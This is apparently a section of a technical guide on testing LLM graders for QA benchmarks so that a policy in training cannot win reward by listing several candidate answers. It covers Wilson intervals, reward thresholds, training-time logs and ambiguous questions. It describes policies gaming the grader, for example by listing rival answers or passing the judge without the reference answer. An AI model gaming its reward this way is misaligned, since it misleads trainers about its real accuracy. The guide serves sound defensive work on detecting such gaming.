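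If the benchmark has three grades, the builder should also decide whether a list counts as INCORRECT or NOT_ATTEMPTED. The wrong answers should be ones that models actually give, and the builder has to check that none of them is also right.

It helps to keep the wording constant across questions at first, so that only the length and order of the lists change. A second batch can vary the wording, with "and" or a comma in place of "or", full sentences, or headings and bullet points. The model that will later be trained can write some of these responses. Inspect's grouped() function reports a separate score for each type of response if the builder labels them.

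### Measuring the acceptance rate

The builder should calculate the acceptance rate separately for each list length and position. Suppose the grader accepts 6 of 200 three-item lists, or 3%. The Wilson interval, which Zhao and colleagues also use for their accuracy figures, gives the range of true rates that fit this result. For an observed rate p among n lists, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

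Here the Wilson interval runs from 1.4% to 6.4%. The simpler formula p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n) gives 0.6% to 5.4%, but it works badly for rare events. For example, if the grader accepted no lists, it would give 0% to 0% for the true rate, while the Wilson interval would run from 0% to 1.9%.

Whether 200 lists are enough depends on the scoring. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a three-item list can't beat a single best guess unless the grader accepts more than a third of such lists, so 6.4% is safely low. Under SimpleQA's F-score, with rejected lists marked NOT_ATTEMPTED, the threshold in the earlier example was about 3%, which lies inside the interval. Even if the grader accepted only 2 lists in 200, the range would be 0.3% to 3.6%, which still includes 3%. With 20 accepted in 2,000, the range would be 0.6% to 1.5%, which is below the threshold.

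The threshold formula p1/S_k assumes that the grader makes no other mistakes, but the test set measures those too. Let a be the acceptance rate for lists with the reference, b for lists without it, c for the reference alone and w for a wrong answer alone. Under right-or-wrong scoring, listing pays when

a·S_k + b(1 − S_k) > c·p1 + w(1 − p1).

In the running example, p1 is 0.30 and S_3 is 0.65. If c is 95%, w is 2% and b is 1%, the threshold for a three-item list is 45%, close to the 46% for an otherwise perfect grader. If b is 10% instead, the threshold drops to 41%. To estimate p1 and S_k for a real model, the trainer can sample many answers to each question, then count how often the most common answer is right and how often the right answer is among the k most common. The trainer should do this separately for hard questions, where a list is most likely to score higher than a single answer.

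Two very different graders can also have the same 3% average. One might accept any list 3% of the time, while the other always accepts lists on six particular questions. Grading the six accepted lists several more times would tell the two apart. The second grader is worse for training on those questions, because the policy may see them repeatedly and would earn the reward every time it listed. Because acceptance can depend on the question, two versions of a list for one question don't count as two independent tests.

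### What to log during training

A grader that rejects handwritten lists may still accept something the policy discovers later, such as the well-formatted wrong answers in Su's unusual run. The trainer should therefore grade a fixed set of held-out questions at regular intervals and log four things:

- **Candidates per answer.** A language model that doesn't see the reference counts the rival answers in each response. The test set can check its counts.
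- **Answer length.** The 90th percentile is useful alongside the median, because lists on a few hard questions barely move the median.
- **The gap between containment and exact match.** This caps the share of answers that are lists containing the reference.
- **Agreement with a second judge.** This is the share of credited answers that another model also accepts, under a prompt that explicitly rejects lists. The second judge should play no part in the reward, or the policy may learn to pass both.

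A single Inspect scorer can return several of these. The example in UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers* records whether the reference appears in the output and whether the response stays within a word limit.

No single number identifies listing. The table shows the combinations to expect as the reward rises.

| What the policy is learning | Candidates per answer | Length | Containment minus exact match | Second judge |
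|---|---|---|---|---|
| To list rival answers | rises | rises somewhat | rises | agrees less |
| To copy out retrieved text | may rise | rises sharply | rises | agrees less |
| To give fuller answers | flat | rises somewhat | rises | still agrees |
| To pass the judge without the answer | flat | varies | flat | agrees less |
| To answer more questions correctly | flat | flat | flat | still agrees |

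When a policy learns to pass the judge without giving the reference answer, the judge's score climbs while containment stays low, as happened in Su's run. Containment and exact match rise together when the policy gets better at the task.

The average number of candidates can understate the problem. If a model gives two candidates on a tenth of its questions and one on the rest, the average is only 1.1. The share of answers with two or more candidates is easier to interpret, especially on questions the model seldom gets right. The trainer should also read some of the credited answers. If 5% of all credited answers are lists, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one.

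### Questions with several right answers

A rule against lists works only if at most one of the listed answers can be correct. *Answering Open-Domain Multi-Answer Questions via a Recall-then-Verify Framework* (Shao and Huang, 2021) gives an example of a question with several correct answers: "When did You Don't Know Jack come out?" The first video game of that name came out in 1995, a film in 2010 and a Facebook game in 2012. The paper also cites an earlier finding that more than half of a sample of Google search queries were ambiguous.

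If the stored reference is "1995", the response "1995 for the first video game, 2010 for the film" should earn credit because it links each date to a meaning of the question, though a strict grader might reject it. The response "1995 or 2010" doesn't explain why there are two dates, so it could equally be a pair of guesses.

The simplest way to repair an ambiguous question is to rewrite it so that it has one answer, as in "When did the first You Don't Know Jack video game come out?" The rewritten question no longer tests whether a model notices the ambiguity. If that matters, the builder can instead store several references, each with the meaning it belongs to, which Inspect's exact() scorer allows. With a containment check, however, each added reference makes it easier for a list of guesses to pass.

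If a question asks for several things, the builder can state in the question how many. For example, SimpleQA's question about John Lennon's Rolls-Royce could have asked the model to name two years. The grader can then require both years and reject any response that adds a third.

For questions where the number of answers can't be stated, Shao and Huang use the F1 between the model's answers and the full set of references. F1 penalises missing answers as well as extra ones, and missing answers can be the larger problem. One system they tested gave only 1,554 of the 3,670 correct answers covered by the passages selected for it.

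The test set should include some questions that require several items in the answer, with complete answers in a different order from the reference. Yan and colleagues found that graders often wrongly rejected such answers. GPT-4o judged 87.1% of responses correctly when the answer consisted of several numbers, compared with 94.8% for numerical answers overall. A new instruction to reject lists could make graders wrongly reject more of these answers.

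Some apparent grading errors will be faults in the questions or labels. When Zhao and colleagues examined 80 cases where their grader still disagreed with the benchmarks, they attributed 53 to annotation problems or ambiguity and 27 to the grader.
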